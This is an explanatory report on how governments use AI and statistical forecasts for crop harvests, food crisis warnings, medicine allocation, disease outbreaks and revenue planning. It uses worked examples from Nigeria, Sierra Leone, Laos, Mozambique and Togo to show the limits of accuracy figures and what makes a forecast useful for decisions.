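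Other countries may have steadier harvests. If a country's maize harvest typically changes by 8 per cent from one year to the next, a ministry can forecast it with about 92 per cent accuracy by assuming it will match last year's, without satellite data. Nigeria therefore needs to know how much the system improves on a baseline for each Nigerian crop.

National totals are also easier to get right than local ones, because local errors partly cancel out. Suppose a country has 100 districts with equal harvests, and the typical error in each is 30 per cent. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the national total is 3 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise 97 per cent accuracy for the country while giving local governments figures that are typically off by 30 per cent. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, since one drought or model fault affects many districts,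 so they cancel out less. But a ministry still can't tell from the national figure how accurate the local ones are.

Morocco also offered better conditions for building a model. It has long estimated cereal yields by crop cutting and has had a national forecasting system since 2012, so developers could fit their models to many seasons of measured wheat yields. Nigerian smallholders often grow two or more crops in the same field, such as maize with cowpea. A model that assigns one crop to each parcel will miss the others, and its yield estimate will be less accurate because the image shows the combined greenness of all the crops.

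In Nigeria, the main question is whether farmers have switched crops, and a model with a high accuracy score can still measure this badly. Suppose farmers plant 1 million hectares with maize or rice each year, and the model labels 85 per cent of the land under each crop correctly. If maize falls from 700,000 hectares one year to 600,000 the next, the model will show a fall from 640,000 to 570,000, which understates the change by 30 per cent.

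| | True maize area (ha) | Mapped maize area (ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 700,000 | 640,000 |
| Year 2 | 600,000 | 570,000 |
| Fall | 100,000 | 70,000 |

In the first year the model maps 595,000 hectares of maize correctly and mistakes 45,000 hectares of rice for maize. In the second year the figures are 510,000 and 60,000. The mapped maize area therefore falls by 70,000 hectares, which is only 70 per cent of the actual switch. Statisticians can correct this only if they know how often the model confuses the two crops in Nigeria, and finding out requires visits to a random sample of fields. The government should therefore keep some of the inspections that the platform is meant to replace. It would still save on inspections, because the sample can be much smaller than a full survey.

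If a government doesn't correct an overestimate of the harvest, it can sell reserves or block imports because it expects a larger crop than there is. Overestimated harvests contributed to Malawi's famine of 2001–02.

The supplier, OCP, has a commercial interest in the data. It produces phosphate, a main ingredient of fertiliser, and a map of every parcel, its crop and its estimated yield would show where it could sell more. Getting the map before its competitors would give it an advantage in the Nigerian market. Low yield estimates could also strengthen the case for fertiliser subsidies, which would benefit OCP. The company also needs accurate estimates to plan its own shipments, and there is no sign that anyone has slanted a figure. But a ministry without its own field measurements could not tell a slanted estimate from an honest mistake. Nigeria could reduce the problem by publishing the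 maps for all fertiliser sellers at once and by having a body with no stake in sales measure the sample fields.

### Other plans and second opinions

The Philippine statistics authority, which publishes the official figures, has begun a pilot that uses satellite images and AI to estimate crop production, and the agriculture department is expected to check the results on the ground, according to Xinhua's *Philippines to use AI, satellite technology to improve food security* (2026). A different agency would therefore be able to find the pilot's mistakes.

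Bangladesh plans to forecast shortages as well as harvests. In July 2026 its commerce minister announced an AI system that will analyse ten years of data to predict when goods such as onions or pulses will run short and identify the best time and source for imports. The data will come from the government, open international sources and paid subscriptions. BSS's *Govt to introduce AI-based system for essential commodity supply management* (2026) reports that the minister expects the system to become more effective than human analysis and to do in minutes what now takes long meetings between ministries.

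Ten years is a short record for this purpose, because a crop with one main harvest a year gives the model only ten harvests to learn from, and perhaps two or three serious shortages. The meetings also give agriculture officials who know that the figures are out of date a chance to object. If the AI analysis replaces the meetings, the ministries will need another occasion to contest it. The commerce ministry has begun to train its staff in AI use with a five-day course (BSS, *Training on AI use in trade, economic analysis begins at Commerce Ministry*, 2026), and the state trading corporation also plans to use AI for market analysis (BSS, *TCB plans AI-based market intelligence, storage expansion*, 2026).

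A ministry that can't test its supplier's forecast can at least compare it with another. Paris Peace Forum's *The Africa Agriculture Watch (AAgWa)* describes free AI forecasts from AKADEMIYA2063, an African research organisation, which cover nine staple crops in 47 African countries, down to district level. If the two forecasts differ widely for a district, the ministry has good reason to send inspectors there. Two forecasts can also agree and both be wrong, because models that rely on similar satellite images and the same official statistics can make the same mistake.

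### Forecasting food crises

A good harvest does not prevent hunger if people can't afford food or have fled their farms. Governments and aid agencies therefore classify hunger separately, on the five-phase scale of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from minimal (1) through crisis (3) to famine (5). They normally place an area in the highest phase that applies to at least a fifth of its people. West Africa uses a compatible system, the Cadre Harmonisé (CH), and FEWS NET makes its own classifications on a comparable scale.

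Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast these phases in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. The team, led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assembled monthly data for districts and provinces in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. The models learn to predict the phases assigned by IPC/CH and FEWS NET from 83 variables covering rainfall, soil moisture, vegetation, food prices, armed conflict, displacement, population and past disasters.

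The team used the models to predict whether an area would be in phase 3 or worse, whether it would be in phase 4 or worse, and whether it would deteriorate into crisis or deeper into one. They made each forecast three, six and nine months ahead. To test the models, they trained them on earlier data, forecast the next four months, then moved forward and repeated this. The test resembles real use except that, as the team acknowledges, they filled gaps in the economic data using the whole period, so some inputs may contain information from after the forecast date.

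Only the first target worked well enough to pursue. For the other two, fewer than 5 per cent of cases were positive in half of the test periods. This is a serious limit for a ministry, because it needs warnings of deterioration, and officials already know when a province has been in crisis for two years.

The baseline repeats the area's last known phase. The table gives the scores of the two best models and the baseline for forecasts three months ahead, in areas where the crisis status changed at some point. F1 combines the share of crises that were forecast with the share of crisis forecasts that were correct, and higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a crisis, 0 for none), and lower is better.

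| Labels | Forecast | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC/CH | TabPFN | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| IPC/CH | HistXGBoost | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| IPC/CH | Last known phase | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| FEWS NET | TabPFN | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| FEWS NET | HistXGBoost | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| FEWS NET | Last known phase | 0.74 | 0.20 |

On F1, the models are slightly ahead of the baseline with IPC/CH labels and slightly behind it with FEWS NET labels. They lead more clearly on the Brier score, but as Machefer and colleagues note, that comparison favours the models. The baseline can only forecast 0 or 1, so it receives the maximum penalty of 1 whenever it is wrong, which with IPC/CH labels was 26 per cent of the time. If a ministry instead gave a 74 per cent probability that the last phase would continue, its score would be 0.74 × 0.26² + 0.26 × 0.74², or about 0.19. The same adjustment with FEWS NET labels gives 0.16, which is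 better than HistXGBoost and a little worse than TabPFN. The ministry would have to estimate those percentages from earlier years, so its real score might be somewhat worse. Even so, a clerk with the last assessment and a table of past changes could come close to the best models.

The models have an advantage where there is no recent assessment to repeat. Removing the last known phase from the inputs lowered the scores of the models that tolerate missing data by no more than 7 percentage points. A ministry could use such a forecast for a province that assessors have been unable to reach.

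### Why rare crises are hard to forecast

The scores differ widely between countries. The team used PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over all possible alarm thresholds. A forecast with no skill gets a score equal to the share of cases that are crises. With IPC/CH labels, the model scored 1.000 for Haiti, but 99.6 per cent of Haiti's cases were crises, so a forecast with no skill would have scored 0.996. For Nigeria, the model scored 0.429 on more than 11,000 observations. Only 9.2 per cent of them were crises, so this was almost five times the score of a forecast with no skill.

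Nigeria's low score is thus partly due to arithmetic, and a ministry that compared the two countries' scores would misjudge where the model was useful. But alarms are also less reliable where crises are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 districts are heading into crisis, and a forecast catches 80 per cent of crises (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alarm in 90 per cent of the other districts (its specificity).

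| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No crisis | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 are right, or about 30 per cent. False alarms outnumber true ones because 19 times as many districts have no crisis as have one. If 40 per cent of districts were heading into crisis, the same forecast would give 320 true alarms and 60 false ones, so 84 per cent of the alarms would be right.

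A forecast like this can still be worth using. A district's estimated risk rises from 5 to 30 per cent after an alarm and falls to about 1 per cent without one. Under the cost-loss rule, a ministry should act on the alarm if acting costs less than 30 per cent of the loss it would avoid. That may justify moving some grain closer to the district or sending a survey team, but not a full relief operation. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the forecast's usefulness, because the forecast is right in 895 of 1,000 districts, while one that never gave an alarm would be right in 950.

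*Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), a report by the think tank CSIS with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, describes AI triggers that start preapproved aid instantly. If crises are rare, most of those triggers could be false alarms. Automatic release therefore suits cheap measures best, and a person should decide on expensive ones. The report also calls for sustained funding of data collection, which is needed to work out what share of the alarms was right.

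Crisis frequency does not fully explain the differences in scores. Nigeria scored 0.691 with FEWS NET labels, although crises were rarer, at 6.5 per cent of cases. Kenya also scored higher with FEWS NET labels than with IPC/CH labels (0.807 against 0.636), again with fewer crises. Across countries, the rank correlation between score and crisis frequency was above 0.92 for IPC/CH but only 0.56 for FEWS NET. The two sets of labels cover different years and come from different analysts, and Machefer and colleagues did not separate these effects. A ministry should therefore ask for the scores for its own country and labelling system, because a figure pooled over dozens of countries is of little use to it.

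### Food prices as a predictor

The team used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs that produced it, and found that the forecasts relied most on the local level of food prices. They separately estimated whether unusually high prices cause crises by comparing months when prices were high for a given place with other months there, adjusting for weather, conflict and economic growth. The estimated increase in the probability of a crisis three months after high prices was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.4, so the data are consistent with no effect.

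An input can be useful for prediction without being a cause. Suppose food is always expensive in a remote province with a long-running war, and the province is almost always in crisis. The price level then helps the model identify the province, even if the war causes the hunger. Comparing the province only with itself removes this difference between provinces. Few fair comparisons remained for food prices, so the result does not prove that they are harmless. Sudden price spikes had a small effect of 1.0 percentage point with IPC/CH labels, but no detectable effect with FEWS NET labels.

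Recent armed conflict events had little weight in the models, yet one of the two measures of conflict raised the probability of crisis by 4.9 percentage points, more than any other input with IPC/CH labels.

A ministry that read the SHAP ranking as a list of causes might decide to cap food prices. This would lower measured prices and probably the forecast risk, but hunger could get worse if traders then held back their grain. Some of the price data are estimates from another machine-learning model, built at the World Bank, so an official who questioned the forecast might have to examine two models.

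### Models that learn from analysts

An IPC phase is a judgement that analysts agree on after reviewing surveys, prices, harvests and health data. FEWS NET's experts reach their classifications by constructing scenarios. Machefer and colleagues train their models to predict these judgements, so even a perfect model would only predict what the analysts were going to conclude. If analysts underestimate hunger in places they can't visit, or if a government presses them into a milder classification, the models will learn the same bias and score well for repeating it.

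Because a model needs analysts' assessments as labels, it can replace them only to a limited extent. A ministry or donor might stop paying the analysts if a forecast were nearly as good as their work at a fraction of the cost. As after a cancelled survey, the forecasts would continue, but there would be no new labels to retrain or score the model. The supply of labels is already fragile, as FEWS NET's interruption in 2025 showed. The model is better suited to filling gaps between assessments than to replacing the assessments.

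In other respects, this project is more accountable than most suppliers. The team has published its code and data, so a local university or a ministry with one capable analyst could rerun the tests for its own country.

### CERES and coefficients set by hand

*CERES* (Pedersen, 2026) describes a much simpler system that publishes weekly probabilities of crisis, emergency and famine in 43 countries, 90 days ahead. Pedersen founded the Norwegian company that runs it and sells subscriptions to institutions, though the forecasts are free. The C in the name stands for "calibrated", but Pedersen states that calibration is a design goal and that nobody has yet demonstrated it.

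CERES combines data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, food consumption, prices and the current IPC phase in a formula. Pedersen set its coefficients by judgement, drawing on the literature and on 87 past IPC records. Take a country in phase 3 with a composite stress score of 0.45, a phase score of 0.5 and zero on everything else:

log-odds of crisis = −2.10 + (5.80 × 0.45) + (2.40 × 0.5) = 1.71

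This corresponds to a probability of about 85 per cent. If Pedersen had chosen a value 20 per cent lower, 4.64 instead of 5.80, the probability would have been 77 per cent. In a test that varied all the coefficients at random by up to 20 per cent, the alert level stayed the same in 39 of the 43 countries. The alert levels are therefore fairly stable, but a ministry that applies the cost-loss rule needs the probabilities, which the data have not yet confirmed.

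Pedersen acknowledges that the tests so far can show little. CERES gave its highest alert in all four past crises on which Pedersen tried it, but these were among the worst of the period, all four places were already in phase 3 or 4, and Pedersen knew about them when choosing the coefficients. In another check, on about 17 of the 87 records, the formula scored 0.84, where random ranking scores 0.5, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.00. Pedersen calls this consistent with chance, although the interval lies entirely above 0.5. A stronger reason to discount the result is that Pedersen had already used the same 87 records to choose the coefficients.

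The main test of CERES is its public ledger, in which it records every forecast before the outcome is known and grades it afterwards. Pedersen planned the first scores for June 2026 and a full comparison of forecast probabilities with actual frequencies for March 2027. A ministry with no modelling skills could use the ledger to look up how often past warnings for its country were right, which few suppliers allow.

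However, the grading has weaknesses. The first scores require only 100 forecasts, which weekly forecasts for 43 countries reach in less than three weeks, and most of those would repeat the previous week's. Pedersen's main measure of skill compares CERES with the historical frequency of crises, an easier benchmark to beat than the last known phase. An outcome counts as a crisis only if IPC reports one within 30 days of the forecast date. Taken literally, this rule would record "no crisis" for any country where IPC published nothing in that window, so a correct warning there would count as a false alarm.

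## Disease and medicine-demand forecasts in health ministries

Health ministries use forecasts to decide where to send medicines and when to prepare for outbreaks. Because they make these decisions every few weeks or months, they can learn whether a forecast helped much sooner than a food ministry that decides on grain imports once a year. Sierra Leone uses a machine-learning tool to divide a limited stock of medicines among more than a thousand health facilities. Laos, Togo and Mozambique are working with Chap, open-source software that adds disease forecasts to a country's health records system.

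### Allocating medicines from a spreadsheet

Sierra Leone introduced free care and medicines for pregnant women and children under five in 2010. At the start of each quarter, the National Medical Supplies Agency sends 70 to 100 products from its warehouses in Freetown, the capital, to the country's 16 districts, which deliver them to hospitals and clinics. *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Chung, 2024) reports that 42 per cent of the facilities' needs went unmet in the first quarter of 2022. Some clinics had too much of a medicine while others had none.

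At that time the agency's staff worked out the shares in a complex Excel spreadsheet, based mainly on average demand over the previous three months. A nonprofit organisation maintained the spreadsheet and helped with the decisions. Staff were so short of time that they sometimes used the previous quarter's requests.

A three-month average can also keep a clinic short of medicine indefinitely, because clinics record the doses they hand out and not the patients they turn away. Suppose 30 patients a month need a medicine, and the clinic receives 30 doses for the quarter. It hands out all of them in the first month and none in the next two, so its average is 10 a month. The agency then sends another 30 doses for the next quarter, and the clinic runs out again after a month. The standard correction leaves out the months without stock:

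monthly demand = doses handed out / (months covered − months out of stock)

In the example this gives 30 / (3 − 2) = 30 doses a month, so the clinic should get 90 for the quarter. But the correction works only if the clinic reported when it ran out, and about 40 per cent of the monthly consumption records from Sierra Leone's facilities were missing.

### Forecasting demand from poor records

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania worked with the agency and the health ministry on a replacement. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version that covered eight medicines at 1,040 facilities. Each of the 8,320 combinations of medicine and facility had at most 34 monthly records. The team discarded records in which the stock figures did not add up or were all zero. About 137,000 records remained, roughly 16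 per combination, which is too few to train a separate model for each.

They therefore trained a single model on all the facilities and medicines together, a technique called multi-task learning. If clinics with good records show that demand for a medicine rises in the rainy season, the model can forecast a similar rise at a clinic with only three months of usable data. The model used 40 inputs for each facility, including its region, the month and demand over the past ten months.

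Gaps in clinic data create a fairness problem. Understaffed clinics are the least able to send in reports, and discarding inconsistent records removes even more of their data. A forecasting model trained on the remaining records relies mainly on better-served clinics, but demand at poor, remote clinics may follow a different pattern.

The team added an estimate of demand that does not depend on a clinic's records. They used travel time to work out which settlements were within reach of each facility, and satellite images of vegetation as a sign of where people live and work. They then used census counts of women and children in each catchment area to estimate how much medicine the facility should need. This starting estimate, which statisticians call a prior, affects the forecast most when a clinic has few records and less as records build up.

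In a simplified example, the population estimate for a clinic is 30 treatments a month, and the team gives it the same weight as six months of records. If the clinic has only two usable months, averaging 10 treatments, the combined estimate is (2 × 10 + 6 × 30) / 8 = 25. If it has 24 months with the same average, the combined estimate is (24 × 10 + 6 × 30) / 30 = 14.

The population estimate can be wrong in ways a census does not show. *Behind the Paper*, the lead researcher's account of the project, describes visits to small clinics that were often unreliable or closed, so patients in urgent need travelled to larger facilities. An allocation based only on where people live would send medicine to closed clinics. Agency staff who know which clinics are open can correct this, and they have the final say over every allocation.

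### Why the most accurate forecast can give a worse allocation

Forecast models are usually trained to minimize error across all cases. Chung and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the number of patients left without medicine, which can require a different forecast. Suppose an agency has 100 doses to distribute between two clinics, each of which will have 100 patients who need the medicine. Clinic A already has 300 doses and clinic B has 20. The agency sends each clinic the difference between its forecast demand and its stock, and keeps any remaining doses in reserve. Forecasting 50 patients instead of 100 would leave 50 patients without medicine at clinic B but none at clinic A.

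| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Total forecast error | Patients without medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses in stock | 300 | 20 | | |
| Actual demand | 100 | 100 | | |
| Forecast 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Forecast 2 | 160 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

With forecast 1, the agency sends 50 doses to clinic B, which then has 70 doses for 100 patients. With forecast 2, it sends 80 and every patient gets treated. Forecast 2 has twice the total error, but all of that error is in the forecast for clinic A, which has plenty of medicine anyway.

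To steer the model towards forecasts like this one, Chung and colleagues give each past record a weight and minimise the weighted error:

weighted error = sum of (weight × difference between forecast and actual demand)

A clinic's weight is how much the allocation changes when the clinic's forecast changes by one dose, multiplied by how much unmet demand changes when the allocation changes by one dose. A small change in clinic A's forecast doesn't change what the agency sends, so its weight is 0. At clinic B, each extra dose in the forecast leads to one more dose sent and one more patient treated, so its weight is 1. Forecast 1 has a weighted error of 30 and forecast 2 has 0. The team runs the allocation once on past data to find the weights, then retrains the model with them.

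The model is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each forecast demand, so it also produces a range of possible demand for each clinic. The software looks for the allocation with the lowest average unmet demand across these forecasts. An extra dose helps only if a clinic would otherwise run out, so the software in effect sends each dose to the clinic most likely to need it.

Chung and colleagues tested the method on a month of data held out of training. Unmet demand averaged 1.3 per cent across the eight medicines, against 15 per cent with the agency's spreadsheet. At ten facilities that received small allocations, unmet demand was 11 per cent with the new training and 17 per cent when the same kind of model was trained in the ordinary way. These figures cover a single month and only the demand that clinics recorded, so they may leave out patients who found an empty shelf.

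The method makes the forecast less useful for other purposes. If the agency also had to decide how much to buy for both clinics, it would do better with forecast 1, which gives a total of 170, than with forecast 2, which gives 260, because the true figure is 200. Forecast 2 is still better for allocation. Raeth and Ludwig similarly found that the better of two weather models depended on the decision. The weights also rely on stock records. If clinic A's 300 doses had expired and nobody had recorded it, the agency would send the clinic nothing, and the model would have had little training in forecasting its demand.

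### The five-district pilot

The agency and the researchers introduced the tool in stages, beginning with five districts. The abstract of the project's public dataset, *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines* (2026), reports an estimated 19 per cent rise in consumption of the allocated products in those districts. The team used synthetic difference-in-differences, which estimates what would have happened without the tool from a weighted mix of other districts whose combined consumption had followed a similar trend before the rollout. For example, if the pilot districts would have handed out an estimated 110 doses without the tool and actually handed out 131, the estimated rise is 19 per cent.

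Medicine consumption rose by 32 per cent at facilities the old system had served poorly, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service. CHIBE's *AI tool helps get needed medicine throughout Sierra Leone* adds that the gains at rural facilities did not come at the expense of urban ones.

Consumption is the amount of medicine that clinics record as handed out. It is a better measure than deliveries because it excludes medicine left unused on a shelf. The team uses it as a proxy for access, and it is good evidence that more medicine went to places where people wanted it. But it does not show whether fewer mothers or children died. Consumption would also rise if staff gave each patient more or recorded diverted medicine as dispensed. The dataset includes control products, which can be used to check whether clinics were reporting more of everything.

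The estimate would also overstate what the country as a whole could gain if the pilot districts received a larger share of a fixed stock, because the comparison districts would then have received less. Even if the estimate is accurate, better allocation would leave much of the shortage in place. The agency met 58 per cent of needs in early 2022, and a 19 per cent increase would raise that to about 69 per cent.

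The rest depends mostly on how much medicine arrives. International donors provide 70 to 80 per cent of the supply, and the amounts vary widely. For magnesium sulphate, which prevents and treats seizures in pregnancy, the average supply in 2022–23 was about 20,700 units, with a standard deviation of about 20,500. The agency also has too few trucks and usually takes almost a month to supply all the districts. Concern's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* describes further delays caused by poor roads and heavy rain.

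### Who maintains the tool now

The government has since extended the tool nationwide. It covers more than 70 products for an estimated 2 million women and children, and its servers cost $30 a month. The researchers have transferred ownership to the government, and the software runs automatically, from data extraction to allocation.

Neither Penn Today nor CHIBE names the people who maintain it. Both report that it needs no additional workforce, which suggests the agency's existing staff look after it, perhaps with informal help from the researchers. Three of the agency's employees and one from the health ministry co-authored the published study, so some people in government know the system well. But with software like this, someone has to notice when a clinic's data stop arriving, add new medicines, update the population estimates and retrain the model when patterns of illness change.

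Sierra Leone's wider medicine-supply system gives some reason for concern. For *Factors influencing pharmaceutical supply chain integration in the public health system* (2026), Kolipha-Kamara, Vandy and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run or support the system, and found that staff losses, reliance on partners and mistrust over who owns the data were holding it back. If the four co-authors left, the government would own software that nobody in its offices could repair.

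According to Penn Today, officials feared when the project began that an AI tool from abroad might take their jobs, or leave them responsible if something went wrong. The lead researcher, Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, spent weeks training them in Freetown and made the new application look like the spreadsheet they already used. Anyone can use the public dataset to compare the model's allocations for two quarters with the spreadsheet's and with estimates based on population alone. The researchers added random noise to the stock figures for privacy, so outsiders cannot reproduce the decisions exactly, but the agency has the original figures and could repeat the comparison every quarter.

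### Chap and the weekly dengue forecast in Laos

Sierra Leone's tool relies on DHIS2, free software that health ministries use to collect reports from their clinics. More than 75 countries use it as their national health records system. The HISP Centre at the University of Oslo develops it, and a network of 24 independent local groups helps governments run it. The centre and its partners built Chap on top of DHIS2 so that ministries could forecast diseases affected by the weather, such as malaria and dengue, from data they already hold.

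Chap is a platform that can run many forecasting models. It combines case records and climate data, passes them to the model the ministry has chosen, and sends the results back to DHIS2. Because the code is open and runs on servers that the country manages, no foreign supplier can switch it off the way Google shut down its dengue estimates in 2015.

Laos has taken this furthest. *Climate & Health at DAC2026*, an AI-generated summary of the project's 2026 conference that carries an error warning, gives a rough timetable. Climate data arrive daily, and health staff submit case reports on Monday. The system produces dengue forecasts on Tuesday and sends alerts to provincial health offices that evening. DHIS2's *Laos*, the project's own profile of the country, confirms the main elements. Staff review the forecasts each week on the national emergency operations centre's dashboard, and alerts go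 out automatically when figures pass a set threshold.

If Monday's reports cover the previous calendar week, a patient who fell ill on the first day of that week enters the forecast eight days later. The forecast therefore has to cover that delay before it can give any advance warning. According to the conference summary, staff still had to start some steps by hand in June 2026, and the country profile listed the system as a pilot in July.

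An alert is useful only if provincial staff know how to respond. In December 2025, the World Health Organization and the health ministry trained national and provincial officials to link alerts to agreed actions, such as controlling mosquitoes, preparing clinics and laboratories, and informing the public (WHO, *Strengthening national and subnational capacity for dengue preparedness through EWARS*, 2025). EWARS is the statistical early-warning model that produces the forecasts within Chap.

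The published evidence on its accuracy is thin. *Operational climate-sensitive disease forecasting* (Jayatilleke, 2026) reports fitting the model to data up to 2022 and comparing its forecasts with dengue cases in 2023. The forecasts followed the epidemic closely, but the abstract gives no error figures. A close match on a chart can be misleading, because case numbers in an epidemic tend to rise over several weeks. If weekly cases are 50, 100, 200 and 400, a forecast that simply repeats the previous week's figure gives 50, 100 and 200 for the last three weeks. Its curve has the same shape as the real one, but each forecast is half the true number. It would be more useful for Laos to know how many weeks before the rise the model would have issued an alert, and how many alerts it would have issued in years without an outbreak.

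### Malaria forecasts in Mozambique

Chap's design came partly from earlier projects that never reached routine use. Before 2024, Mozambique had two malaria forecasting projects, which DHIS2 (2025) describes. The health ministry's project used a model from a researcher at Lancaster University and displayed the results on a dashboard. When the Oslo team read the code, they found that the link supplying climate data had stopped working, so the model was producing forecasts from past malaria cases alone. Staff also had to move data between systems by hand, and nobody had yet been able to evaluate how well the forecasts worked.

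This fault would have been hard to see from the dashboard, because a forecast based on past cases would still rise in the usual malaria season and fall afterwards. It would look wrong only in a year with unusual weather, when the climate data mattered most. Only somebody with access to the code and time to read it could have found the cause. The country's National Institute of Public Health ran the other project, and the Oslo team could not get its code at all.

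The Lancaster researcher had meanwhile improved the original model, but to use the new version, Mozambique's team would have had to repeat all the work of adapting it to local data and computers. Chap avoids this by separating the statistical model from the software that fetches data, scores forecasts and displays results. A ministry can replace one model with another and run several on the same data to see which does best. It can also run a model with and without climate data to see whether that data improves the forecast.

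Running Chap still takes skilled people. According to the conference summary, an official from Mozambique's health ministry told delegates that the platform was working and alerts were arriving, but the ministry depended heavily on partners for maintenance. The official wanted the government to include Chap in its national planning. The summary describes Chap as deployed across the country, but DHIS2's July 2026 profile of Mozambique still lists malaria early warning as a pilot, which is probably the safer description.

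In Laos, the local office of a Vietnam-based HISP group handles server administration and custom software. In Togo, the ministry owns and maintains its systems with technical support from HISP West and Central Africa. These partners are closer than Oslo and know the local systems, but the ministries still need them.

The partners' funding is uncertain. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for the first phase of the climate work, which ended in February 2026. Norway's aid agency and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, have since provided money (DHIS2 (2026)). HISP Centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028* reports that falling income made the centre cut its core staff by 15 per cent, and that it plans to introduce a shared service fee for DHIS2. If the centre closed, Mozambique could keep running its copy of Chap because the code is open, but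 it would have to fix security flaws and software faults itself or pay someone else to.

### Risk maps for Togo's malaria campaign

Togo uses its climate and health data to plan preventive treatment before the malaria season begins. In much of West Africa, malaria surges each year with the rains and kills mostly young children. Governments therefore give children monthly rounds of preventive medicine during the season, a practice known as seasonal malaria chemoprevention. Each round protects a child for about a month, so a district with a four-month season needs four rounds. If it held only three, its children would be unprotected for a month.

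Togo's health ministry used to work out each district's needs by hand, at intervals of three years or more. According to DHIS2's *Togo*, a dashboard now does this automatically from rainfall data and past malaria cases, and an application identifies the months of peak rain in each district. According to the conference summary, the maps showed which districts needed a longer campaign, and the ministry used them to ask the Global Fund to pay for a fourth round there.

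These maps show when and where malaria is usually worst, whereas Chap, which is still being tested in Togo, is a tool the ministry there hopes to use to predict cases in each district several months ahead. The maps are easier to check than forecasts because staff can compare them with rainfall and case records. They are adequate for a campaign that depends mainly on how long the season normally lasts. A forecast would improve on them only in a year when the season was unusually long or severe.

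### From cases to medicines

Even with a good forecast of malaria cases, a ministry still has to estimate how much medicine to send. *From Cases to Consumption* (Halgamuwe Hewage, 2025) examines when a model built to forecast cases can also forecast medicine use, and when it needs retraining. Medicine records are less complete than case records, and stockouts at clinics distort them.

The simplest way to turn a disease forecast into a medicine forecast is to multiply the expected cases by the share of patients who come to public clinics and by the tablets each one needs. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 2,000 cases in a district and each patient needs 12 tablets. If half the patients come to public clinics, the district needs 12,000 tablets. If 70 per cent come, it needs 16,800, which is 40 per cent more. The share can change even if the number of cases does not, for example when a private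 pharmacy closes or when word spreads that the clinic has medicine again. A ministry therefore needs local treatment records as well as a disease forecast.

### When supplies follow a fixed schedule

A forecast can change an outcome only if someone can still act on it. The conference summary gives the example of a country that buys mosquito nets and insecticide on a schedule fixed for several years. Even a highly accurate malaria forecast cannot speed up delivery of the nets if it comes after the ministry has placed its order.

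The cost-loss rule gives the same result. Suppose a forecast in March gives a 90 per cent chance of a severe malaria season starting in June, but the next nets will not arrive for two years. Ordering more nets now would prevent none of this season's illness, so the avoided loss is zero and no probability is high enough to justify the cost. The forecast has no value for this decision because the ministry would do the same without it.

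Yearly ordering makes short-term forecasts less useful. In Ethiopia, health facilities estimate their medicine needs for the whole year and regional hubs combine the estimates, according to *The prediction of essential medicine demand using machine learning and traditional methods*. A forecast that is reliable only three months ahead can help the hubs move stock between facilities, but it comes too late to change the yearly order.

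The timing of each decision therefore determines what kind of forecast a ministry can use:

| Decision | How often it comes up | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dengue response in Laos | Weekly | Cases in the coming weeks |
| Medicine allocation in Sierra Leone | Quarterly | Demand at each facility over three months |
| Preventive malaria medicine in Togo | Yearly | Length and timing of the season in each district |
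| Nets on a fixed schedule | Every few years | Average risk in each district over several years |

Sierra Leone's tool suits the decision it supports because it allocates medicine already in the warehouse. It cannot make donors send more, but its estimates of unmet need could strengthen a request for more medicine, as Togo's maps reportedly did for its campaign.

A ministry can also make its schedule more flexible by keeping some supplies in reserve. If it buys 1 million nets for 20 districts and holds back 50,000, it can send those to a district where the forecast risk is high. Every district then starts with 5 per cent fewer nets, so the reserve is worthwhile only if its nets prevent more illness in the threatened district than they would have prevented elsewhere. Moving nurses, test kits or existing medicine between districts may be cheaper because it requires no new purchase.

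Forecasting systems increasingly compete with treatment for money. Climate and health projects will have to share national budgets with diagnostic tests and medicines in the Global Fund's next grant cycle, according to the conference summary. A ministry that cannot change its deliveries for three years would get more from spending the money on tests and medicines, or on negotiating a contract that lets it move deliveries forward, than on forecasting.

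## Growth and revenue forecasts in budget offices

A health ministry's budget for medicines and tests depends on a forecast that the finance ministry makes months before the financial year begins. Finance officials estimate how fast the economy will grow, work out how much tax that growth should bring in, and give each ministry a spending limit, or ceiling. AI has so far played little part in this work in poor countries, but many governments already rely on an outside body, the IMF, for their growth forecasts.

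### From a growth forecast to a spending ceiling

The simplest revenue forecast needs three numbers:

next year's revenue = this year's revenue × (1 + buoyancy × nominal growth)

Nominal growth is growth in the money value of GDP, so it includes inflation as well as extra output. Buoyancy is how fast revenue grows relative to nominal GDP. With a buoyancy of 1.1, revenue rises 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent of nominal growth.

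Suppose a government collects 1,000 million this year, its revenue grows 1.1 times as fast as the economy, and its finance ministry forecasts economic growth of 12 per cent. The ministry expects to collect 1,000 × (1 + 1.1 × 0.12) = 1,132 million next year, and the government commits to spending that amount. If the economy grows by only 9 per cent, the government collects 1,099 million and is 33 million short.

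To set the ceilings, the ministry adds the grants and loans it expects, subtracts payments it can't avoid, such as interest on its debt, and divides the rest. Many countries forecast each tax separately and then add up the forecasts, according to *Objective economic assumptions*, a guide from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The arithmetic for each tax is similar.

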